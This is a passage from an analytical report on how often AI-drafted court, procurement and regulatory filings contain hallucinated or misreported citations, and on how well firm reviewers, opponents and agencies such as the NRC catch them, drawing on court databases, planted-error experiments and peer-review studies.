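These figures would be more useful if we knew how many errors people make in the same documents. Drug companies have several layers of review for their filings, but *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* (Viswanathan, 2026) points out that these checks "ensure accuracy but do not quantify it". Reviewers pass or fail each document, and nobody records how many errors the average one contains.

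Viswanathan, head of engineering at a company that sells AI drafting tools, proposes a quality index to fill this gap. In her example, a draft states that a product remained stable for 24 months when the study had run for only 23. Correcting this changes one character out of 117, and the passage scores 82.25 out of 100. Accuracy counts for a quarter of the index, so the passage would score 69.75 even if its accuracy were rated zero, slightly more than the first Takeda draft got on its own scale. The index could be useful for tracking a tool over time, but its score doesn't show whether the product is stable for 24 months, which a regulator needs to know.

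The Takeda study could have supplied a baseline, because the researchers had human-written summaries of the same studies, but they did not report scores for those summaries on the same scale. They note that their percentages are "not relative to human level". AutoIND's first toxicology draft scored 32 percent for completeness, but we don't know what a person's first draft or the version that the FDA cleared would have scored.

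The best evidence about human-written filings comes from *Value of medical writing* (Cooper, Chamberlain James and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed reviewers at drug agencies before ChatGPT existed. The survey received 32 responses, but only 22 or 23 people answered most of the questions about quality. Of these, 87 percent said they sometimes or often encountered quality problems. Their most frequent complaint was excessive length and repetition, which was also one of the main faults in the AI drafts.

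Data errors ranked low in the survey, possibly because many companies catch them before filing, as Cooper and colleagues suggest. But reviewers who check few numbers against the underlying data would also report few data errors, even if the filings contained many.

Other kinds of writing give a rough idea of how often people make these mistakes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked whether medical papers represented their sources correctly. It found errors in 16.9 percent of citations and serious errors in 8 percent, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that one person extracting data from research papers makes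 errors about 30 percent of the time, counting even small discrepancies.

The 8 percent rate of serious citation errors isn't directly comparable to the 7.2 percent rate of critical inaccuracies in MadeAi's summaries. The first is a share of citations in published papers, the second is a share of sentences in unedited summaries, and the researchers defined a serious error differently. Still, human-written papers also contain serious errors, so zero errors is the wrong standard for judging an AI draft.

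*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared AI and expert summaries of the same medical papers. It looked for summaries that stretched a finding, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. In a separate test on abstracts, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The comparison with experts used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it may overstate the gap today. Claude models, which the study tested only on abstracts, did not generalise significantly more than the original texts.

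Hospital studies disagree on how AI-drafted documents compare with those written by people. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, experts who knew which reports were AI-assisted rated them above physicians' own on most measures, but below them on allergies, where a mistake can be dangerous. UW Medicine (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which AI-written clinical notes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness compared with human-written notes. The tools and tasks differed, so a firm could not use either result to predict how well its own tool would do.

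The comparisons closest to regulatory work favour AI, but they are weak. *AI-Assisted RWE Study Design and Reporting* (2026) reports that users preferred AI-written study documents to human ones in 93 percent of cases, but the sample was small. Users may also prefer a well-organised document without noticing a wrong number in it. In pharmaphorum's *Balancing efficiency with risks*, a vendor claims 96 percent factual accuracy for its AI drafts and calls this "comparable to human writers". At that rate, a filing with 1,000 factual statements would contain 40 false ones, which could be trivial or serious.

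A fair comparison would also have to use finished filings, because firms normally review drafts by both people and models. Review may add less than firms assume. *Missed Opportunities in the Review and Revision of Clinical Study Reports* (Bernhardt and Cuppan, 2012) followed two cases at a large drug company and found that review did not demonstrably improve the reports' quality.

Regulators receive the finished filings, so they are best placed to see whether quality has changed since firms began using language models, but few seem to have kept the records they would need. In Cooper and colleagues' survey, only three reviewers said their agency collected data on document quality, and 90 percent said it kept no record of which applicants regularly sent in poorly written documents.

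## What do court filings show about who catches AI errors?

Few agencies seem to record the errors they find in filings, but judges often describe them in published decisions. Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, was the first prominent case about citations invented by AI. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

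Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected court cases involving AI hallucinations in a public database since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by late November 2026. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Nearly every entry therefore involves an error that someone noticed and a judge then wrote about.

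Many filings misreport real cases, though invented ones get most of the publicity. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that when the database had 2,203 matters, 933 (42 percent) involved a party citing a real authority for a point the authority does not support. Some of those filings also contained invented cases. A reader who checks only whether each case exists would miss the misreported ones.

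New cases have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The year's total of 1,390 is still well above the roughly 940 cases from all earlier years combined.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions months after the courts issue them. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, so he has since added more than 200 decisions from 2025 or before. Additions on that scale could erase the drop between the second and third quarters, but probably not the drop in the fourth. That quarter was more than half over when he had logged 117 decisions from it.

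### Errors that opponents found

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, spotted the errors. On 18 April Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge and acknowledged that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

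*Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm told the judge it had comprehensive policies and training on the use of AI. The firm then reviewed all its filings in the matter and found some clerical errors but no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm was evidently able to check its filings thoroughly, but it did so after an opponent had complained.

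In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute, a co-defendant's lawyer told the lawyer who had filed a brief that it contained errors, then went to the court after seeing no correction, *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* reports (Barago, 2026). The brief had 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. The lawyer who filed it went on to cite more fake cases, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

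Sometimes the filer's own side catches the error. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, used Google's Bard chatbot to look for cases that supported ending his court supervision early. His attorney cited three invented cases in a filing. Another of Cohen's lawyers, Danya Perry, found that they did not exist and told the court, according to Charlotin.

Regulators' lawyers can find errors too, as counsel for the regulator did in one London tribunal case. They have the same reason to look as any other opponent, because an argument that relies on an invented precedent is easy to refute. Courts can also award fees for this work. In an October 2025 ruling that Barago describes, the court awarded a lawyer fees for the time spent on the other side's false citations and barred the other side from replacing them with new ones.

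### Errors that opponents missed

In 2026, appeal judges preparing for oral argument in Landberg v. City of New York noticed that the plaintiff's brief cited at least three cases that seemed fictitious. Ten other citations misrepresented the law. Neither of the opposing lawyers had mentioned these errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

The judges asked both of them why. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned the city. Lawyers normally read an opponent's brief this way, but it left the rest unchecked. The defendants had already won in the lower court and won again on appeal, so they may have seen little to gain from looking up every case.

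Government lawyers have missed such errors too. In Perez-Castillo v. Blanche, a federal appeals court found that about half the cases cited in a brief against the government either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to that court. The judges fined the lawyer who signed the brief $5,000. They also asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have caught the errors, and suggested that it could have been more diligent.

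ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several other cases of missed errors. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal, the opposing side apparently learned of the fabricated citations only when the court raised them. The court fined the filer $10,000 but refused to award the opposing side its legal fees, partly because it had not alerted the court to the fabrications. A court in Minneapolis complained that it "should not be left as the last line of defense".

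Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers checking each other's work might once have looked up only the citations that seemed odd or supported an unusual point. Language models are good at producing citations that look ordinary, so lawyers who check this way will miss many of the models' errors.

### Errors that reached a ruling

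In a California dispute over a pet dog, false citations got past both opposing counsel and the trial judge. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing to share custody of the dog with Munoz's former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. His lawyer answered the letter without noticing that the cases were fake, then cited them in a proposed order, which the judge adopted.

Torres appealed, and the appeals court agreed that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases. But it held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the order. Three legal professionals had handled the citations, and two of them had assumed the cases existed because they had already appeared earlier. An agency that reuses an applicant's wording in its own evaluation could pass on an error in the same way.

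Judges also introduce errors. In 2025 Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after a lawyer told the court that it contained made-up quotations and misstated cases, according to Cronkite News (2025). Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, retracted an order that included false information from the AI search tool Perplexity. He said the order was an early draft that had skipped the usual review.

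There is also direct evidence that courts leave errors unidentified. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a federal judge in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through an AI checker he built and reports that it identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. He offers the checker to users, so he has an interest in its success, but readers can look up the citations themselves.

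### Corrections that kept the false claim

Finding an error doesn't guarantee that the filer will fix it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes Leiske v. Kidd, in which a lawyer learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases said. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had written rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm.

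In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' side cited 15 fake cases and used eight fabricated quotations in three briefs over five months, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Their lawyers then deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them, which the court called a cover-up. Fines and fees came to about $110,000, the largest sum in the database for a US case involving a lawyer, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

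Regulators could run into the same problem when they ask an applicant about a source. Suppose a reviewer asks for the test report behind a leak rate, and the applicant responds by deleting the reference. The false citation is gone, but the leak rate still has no basis, and the next reader has one less reason to doubt it.

### Who finds most of the errors?

Charlotin's database has no column for who found the error. He records the court, the type of party, the AI tool, the kind of hallucination and the penalty. Some entries include a summary describing how the error was found, but many don't. Bloomberg Law reports that opposing counsel often point out fake cases and that judges sometimes find them, and the public evidence is not much more precise than that.

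The cases above can't provide the missing shares either, because reporters and law librarians chose them for being striking. A researcher could sort all 2,334 decisions, but the tally would probably still understate what opponents find. If an opponent phones the filer and the filer quietly withdraws the brief, the judge may never write about it, whereas judges are much more likely to mention errors they find themselves. Charlotin told NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were many more cases, because courts and parties find them embarrassing and prefer not to address them (Michigan Public, 2025).

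Errors that a law firm catches before filing don't appear in court decisions, so court records cover only the last two of the three points at which someone can catch an error in a filing. The database doesn't show whether internal review stops nearly all AI errors or hardly any.

The records do show who gets caught. By Vaquill's count, 885 (59 percent) of the 1,492 US entries in mid-October 2026 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64 percent of its entries under self-represented people and 18 percent under lawyers. Lee's list includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that it can't be used to compare error rates between groups. People without lawyers often lack access to commercial legal databases, so their cases are weak evidence about a drug or nuclear company with its own experts.

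The lawyers' cases are a closer match. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, examined 114 of them from US courts, up to October 2025. Of the firms, 90 percent had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. The plaintiff's side had filed the errors in 56 percent of cases and the defence in 31 percent. The AI tool is known in only 34 cases, half of which involved ChatGPT.

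These cases don't establish that large organisations, with their layers of review, seldom file such errors. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file. Large firms may also be better at settling the matter before a judge writes about it. Pfefferkorn's sample includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, and the Sullivan & Cromwell case came later.

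Pfefferkorn found only two cases involving government lawyers, and none involving US prosecutors. There have been several since. Charlotin lists a California prosecutor in January 2026, and a government lawyer was involved in Fivehouse v. Department of Defense. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the report quoted in The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A firm that bans AI drafting tools could still file this kind of error if its employees copy from AI search results.

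### How often do models invent citations?

A drafting experiment can show how often models make these errors, which court cases can't. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court.

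The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if it paired one case's name with another's reference, such as its volume and page number.

GPT-3.5 got about 25 percent of its citations wrong by this measure. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

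An error rate that sounds tolerable for one citation can still put errors in most documents. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with the same independent chance of being hallucinated. At a rate of 1.23 percent, about 22 percent of briefs would contain at least one hallucinated citation. At 6.57 percent, about 74 percent would. Real errors probably cluster in briefs on obscure points, which would lower both figures.

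The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. Half the real cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other decisions, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. A lawyer who would recognise a landmark case would have to look up an obscure one. Checking can therefore take more work even while the error rate falls.

These rates are lower bounds because the researchers did not count real cases that the models cited for points the cases don't support. Courts often find that error (933 matters, by Demir's count). Retrieval doesn't eliminate hallucination. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that commercial legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

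Nobody appears to have repeated the drafting experiment with models released in 2026, so it doesn't test Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent decline. The closest evidence is Demir's multiple-choice test, in which each question gives a passage from a court opinion and asks what the case cited there decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar ruling from another case, so the right response was "none of these".

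Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six ordinary language models tested, still chose one of the wrong rulings in 37.8 percent of those questions. The much older GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 85.6 percent. Demir used small, cheap models with little reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Models can also make this error more easily when choosing an answer than when writing a brief, where they can leave out a point they can't support.

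The test suggests how a real case ends up cited for a false claim. A model that has to supply an authority but can't find the right one tends to offer the closest match. A firm that tells a model to cite a source for every statement could get the same result when the firm's documents don't contain the answer.

### Why the case counts give no error rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports a rate of about one recorded AI hallucination case per 41,000 US court cases since January 2023, or 0.002 percent. Clio, which sells software to law firms, based the rate on the roughly 955 US hallucination cases then on record and about 40 million court cases. It notes that the count includes only errors that someone caught, and that most of the 40 million cases may not have involved AI.

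The number of recorded cases depends on four quantities multiplied together:

*recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share of those that someone catches × share of those that a court writes about*

Only the number of entries in the database is known. The same number could result from a low error rate or from a high one, depending on the share of errors that courts catch and describe in writing. Suppose, hypothetically, that lawyers made 100,000 filings with AI. If 2 percent contained a hallucination and courts caught and described half of those, the database would have 1,000 entries. It would also have 1,000 if 20 percent contained a hallucination and courts caught and described one in twenty.

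A falling count is just as ambiguous. The count could fall because better models had reduced the share of filings with an error, as Charlotin thinks has happened, but also because judges had tired of writing about fake citations or models had begun to make errors that opponents are less likely to notice. Charlotin now says there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about invented citations, which are the easiest errors to find, but his database can't support the same conclusion about misreported ones.

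Measuring the error rate requires checking filings that nobody has complained about. Yin (2026) did this for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that the papers of 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. The court database's 2,334 cases in more than three years are not comparable with Yin's figure, because Yin counted individual citations, whether or not anyone had noticed them, and scientists publish a huge number of references.

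Many court filings are public, so researchers could check every citation in a random sample. No one seems to have published such an audit.

### How regulatory filings differ

AI errors got through in court filings even though legal citations are unusually easy to check and the opposing side is well placed to check them. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists, and a lawyer can usually read the relevant pages in an hour. The opponent also has the whole brief, a client who will pay for the reading, and a judge who will listen to complaints.

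Few regulatory filings get as much scrutiny from outsiders as court filings do. The filings in the dispute over the Long Mott reactor came close, but the local group that opposed the reactor could check the firm's claims only against public documents. No opponent reviews a drug company's application to start a trial or a bank's suspicious activity report. Outsiders would probably catch fewer errors in confidential filings like these than the court cases suggest.

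Agency reviewers have some advantages over judges. A judge handles many kinds of disputes, while an FDA toxicologist specializes in toxicology and would probably question a result that made no biological sense. Reviewers can also ask to see the underlying calculation. That helps more with implausible numbers than with plausible ones, which are like invented court cases that look ordinary.

Courts also leave a better public record of errors than agencies do. A judge who finds a fake case often names the lawyer and lists the errors, which lets Charlotin collect them in a database. The dispute over Long Mott's funding claim, by contrast, ended without a ruling on whether the claim was accurate. An agency can get an error corrected by asking the firm a question and receiving a revised page, without any public record that it was an error or that a language model wrote it. The lack of a similar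 database for regulatory filings is therefore very weak evidence that regulated firms make fewer of these mistakes.

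## How do errors get past the firm's reviewers and the agency's?

A firm's reviewer can check every sentence of a draft against its source. Whether she does depends partly on automation bias, people's tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs. Researchers measure this bias by planting errors in AI output and counting the ones people accept.

### How many planted errors do people miss?

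In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to checking a draft against its sources. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had a model write plausible false answers, which made up about 30 percent of the total.

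One group could open the full article, and a second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. A third group read an explanation and was told that it came from a different AI checking the answer. The researchers had actually instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced an argument against a wrong one.

People who read the explanation accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, compared with 71.5 percent for the full article and 64.7 percent for the paragraphs. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 80.8, 85.7 and 83.1 percent. But accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate and lowers accuracy, so the two figures together give the share of wrong answers that each group let through:

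*share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6*

People accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers when they had the explanation, 26 percent when they had the full article and 19 percent when they had the paragraphs. The explanation group kept up its overall accuracy by accepting nearly all the right answers. A firm that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore see little difference between the three methods, even though people with the explanation accepted more than twice as many errors as those with the article. The firm couldn't rely on its reviewers' confidence either, since confidence was about the same in all three groups.

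The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers, and a professional would probably take more care, but expertise gives only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

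Reviewers come to trust an AI-written draft in much the same way, because most of its sentences are correct. Unlike the radiologists reading mammograms, though, they can check a sentence against its source.

Firms could require reviewers to answer questions about a draft before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this on 214 people. Each participant reviewed five AI-written drafts, along with the AI's plan for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants judged these three less accurately than the two without errors.

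Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if one step changed. Those asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those asked what-if questions, but neither group did significantly better than people who answered no extra questions. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful. A firm that chose its review procedure by asking reviewers what helps could therefore pick the less effective one.

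### Missing information

Omissions need a different kind of check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, argues that they can be found only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. A firm that bought the tool to avoid that work has little reason to do it anyway.

*CARE* (2026) reports a small test in which three clinicians compared AI summaries of medical documents with the originals and marked important sentences that were missing. They found 50.4 percent of the omissions. When software also flagged possible omissions, the clinicians marked 60.3 percent, though that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The clinicians had been asked to look for missing material, so a reviewer reading mainly for accuracy would probably find fewer omissions.

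In another planted-error experiment, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). This is some evidence against ranking omissions as the hardest errors to notice, at least in medicine. It also suggests that readers miss many errors that are visible in the text.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech-recognition errors are probably easier to catch, because a misheard word often produces an odd sentence, and a doctor reviewing her own dictation remembers what she said. An engineer checking a chapter that a model compiled from other people's reports has neither advantage.

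### Fluent drafts, long documents and deadlines

When people write a technical document, a vague or clumsy sentence often marks a point where the writer was unsure. A language model can write just as smoothly when it has no source, so the reviewer loses that cue. This probably makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly.

Long filings are also harder to review. Ghosh and colleagues argue that as AI output gets longer, the reviewer's job changes from checking an answer to judging whether the AI took the right approach. In a safety chapter, the reviewer has to judge whether the model chose the right accidents to analyse as well as whether each number is correct. She can check the numbers sentence by sentence, but she has to keep the whole document in mind to judge the choice of accidents.

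Checking every sentence is also slow. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a correct judgement took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article and 25.4 seconds with the AI explanation. At those speeds, a draft with 1,000 factual statements would take about 13 hours to check against the articles, or 7 with the explanations. Engineering reports are much longer and harder than popular science articles, so checking a real filing against them could take weeks. The quickest method also let through the most errors, which is a risk for a firm in a hurry.

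Deadlines then cut into the checking the firm had planned. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a test of a tool meant to make AI answers easier to check by linking them to evidence in research papers. More than half of the participants named lack of time as a barrier to using it properly. They had about twenty minutes for their tasks, and one said they had "depended on the AI more" as a result.

The citations in a retrieval-based draft also help a firm's reviewers only if the schedule includes time to open them. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people did well with short source passages, so a firm could save some of that time by showing the passage beside each sentence. Reviewers would then have to watch for errors that depend on the surrounding text, such as a safety limit that the draft presents as an operating range.

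### How an agency differs from a court

Errors that survive the firm's review go to the agency. The table compares a court brief with three kinds of filing.

| | Court brief | Reactor application | Application to start a drug trial | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an opponent paid to find faults? | Usually | Only if a challenger comes forward and hires someone | No | No |
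| Are the sources public? | Case law is | Regulations and some site data are, but many calculations are not | Mostly not | No |
| Is the filing public? | Usually | Mostly, apart from withheld pages | No | No, the law keeps it secret |
| Can a reader look up a false statement? | Yes, if it is about a published case | Sometimes, but seldom if it is a calculated value | Only with the study reports | Only with the bank's records |

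Annual reports fall somewhere in between, since short sellers scrutinise them but can't see the company's ledgers.

The last row probably matters most because it determines how much work it takes to find an error. To show that a reactor's stated leak rate is wrong, a reviewer needs the design document. If that document is also wrong, she has to redo the calculation, which few outsiders could do even if they were paid.

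Even an easy check, such as searching for a citation, catches no errors if nobody runs it. The papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, are a good test because their reviewers could look up every reference, but no opponent was paid to find faults. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, so the citations got past between 159 and 265 expert reviews in total.

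Samar Ansari of the University of Chester classified the 100 citations and reported in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) that 66 were complete inventions and 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as real researchers credited with a paper they never wrote. About a third came with a link or reference number that belonged to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who looked it up would have found a real article and might have stopped there. Not all of the citations were subtle, and one listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

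One of the invented citations had already appeared in an early version of another paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned it there and repeated it. A regulated firm could similarly repeat an error if it drafts from older applications that nobody has corrected.

The study covers only accepted papers, so it can't show what share of invented citations reviewers catch. Reviewers may have caught many others among the 21,575 submissions. Ansari also relied on findings from GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in finding fakes, though anyone can check those findings by searching for the references. Still, it took a company with that interest to search across the whole conference. For most regulatory filings, nobody outside the agency has a similar motive.

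### Can specialists make up for this?

Agencies can fairly argue that their reviewers are better placed to catch errors than conference reviewers are. Agency reviewers are specialists who can demand the data behind a summary, and the agency can inspect the laboratory that produced the data. Conference reviewers are mostly volunteers who fit the work around their own research, and they have to judge what the authors give them.

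These powers help less with a plausible wrong number, because a reviewer has to doubt a statement before she asks for the data behind it. Similarly, an inspector may confirm that a laboratory kept good records but miss a finding left out of the summary, unless she compares the summary with the records.

Trials of peer review also suggest that expertise alone isn't enough to catch errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training packages helped only modestly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

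Ordinary errors get through as well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 263 mistakes in 60 randomly selected published AI papers, or more than four per paper, all found with an AI checker and confirmed by hand. It classes 86 of them as substantive. Most peer reviewers have less time than agency staff and can't demand the underlying data, so an agency would probably catch more. Still, the figures suggest that a specialist who reads a document carefully can miss serious errors.

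Having two sets of reviewers helps less than it seems to, because the firm's staff and the agency's tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors in a draft are easy to catch and half are hard, and each set of reviewers catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each set then catches half of all the errors. Both sets would miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 81 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall. If their misses were unrelated, only 25 percent of the errors would survive both reviews.

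These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever the firm and the agency check in similar ways. An agency adds the most when it runs a check the firm's reviewers did not, such as doing its own calculation. If it only reads the same text again, it will mostly find errors the firm should have caught already.

### AI errors in documents sent to governments

The clearest cases outside the courts come from bid protests, in which a company challenges how the US government awards a contract. Many of these go to GAO, Congress's audit office. *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, covers the 2025 cases at GAO and four other tribunals that hear federal contract disputes. It lists 31 filings with signs of AI misuse, which led to 20 decisions, 15 warnings and two sanctions. Companies wrote 19 of the 20 decided filings without a lawyer. Three litigants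 admitted using a language model, and eight denied it.

These companies were seeking government contracts, not a regulator's approval, so they are an imperfect comparison for drug or nuclear firms. The five tribunals handle about 3,600 disputes a year, which would put the known cases at just under 1 percent. The true share is probably higher, because most protests at GAO end without a published decision.

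Both opponents and tribunals found errors. In one appeal over a construction contract, the government's lawyers identified false citations in a brief by the contractor's law firm. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals then checked the brief and found more. Over 70 percent of the citations were inaccurate. The law firm admitted using AI and said it had safeguards, which the board called "woefully insufficient".

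GAO has continued to find made-up citations in 2026. In January it admonished a contractor that appeared to have relied on AI in a protest over the repair of surgical instruments (Lyskawa, *GAO Slams Contractor For Fake Citations In Protest*, 2026). In June it could not locate four decisions that a janitorial firm had cited, and the firm apologised (Bloomberg Law, *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction*, 2026). Protesters often cite GAO's own past decisions, so its staff can spot an invented one fairly easily. A nuclear regulator would have the same advantage in checking citations to its own precedents, but not in checking a made-up soil survey.

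A small business called Oready filed 15 protests at GAO in eight months. GAO dismissed several of them in September 2025 because the company had repeatedly cited decisions that did not exist (*Oready, LLC*). In another protest, Oready claimed that its evidence was on specific pages of a document that had no such pages. Burr & Forman consider this a hallucination. GAO treated it like any other factual error and did not mention AI.

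This small case may be the best guide to how agencies record AI errors in technical filings. An invented precedent is a recognised sign of AI use, so officials mention AI when they find one. An invented page reference or test result looks like an ordinary mistake, so the official who corrects it has no particular reason to ask how it got there.

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is the best-known case from consulting, though Deloitte wrote it as a paid adviser, not as a company seeking approval. Ansari notes that Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 after the discovery of fabricated citations in the report. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after the government had published the report, so they had got past both Deloitte's review and the government's.

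Governments make these errors too. Journalists at the news site NOTUS exposed fabricated citations in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report after it was published. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. Once an official document like this is online, thousands of people could check it, including journalists with a good reason to look.

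None of these documents is a drug or reactor application. Such errors may actually be less common in those applications, because drug and nuclear firms employ professional writers and review their drafts several times. Firms have also only recently begun to draft applications with language models, so some AI-written text may not have reached an agency yet.

But the public would be unlikely to hear about these errors even if they were common. Outsiders exposed the Deloitte and "Make America Healthy Again" citations by looking up the references in published documents. They can't read an application to start a drug trial or look up the calculations behind a reactor design. An agency can also get an error corrected without leaving a public record.

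Suppose there would be a 10 percent chance of a public case by now if serious AI errors were common in these applications. Someone who initially thought such errors were equally likely to be common or absent, and who has seen no public case, should lower the probability that they are common only from 50 to about 47 percent.

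## Do regulators have the staff and the tools to check what they receive?

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, or about a sixth of its initial staff of just under 3,000. The agency also has shorter deadlines and expects many more applications for advanced reactors. Its specialists can catch errors that outsiders can't, but only if they have time to read the pages that contain them.

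### Departures and deadlines at the NRC

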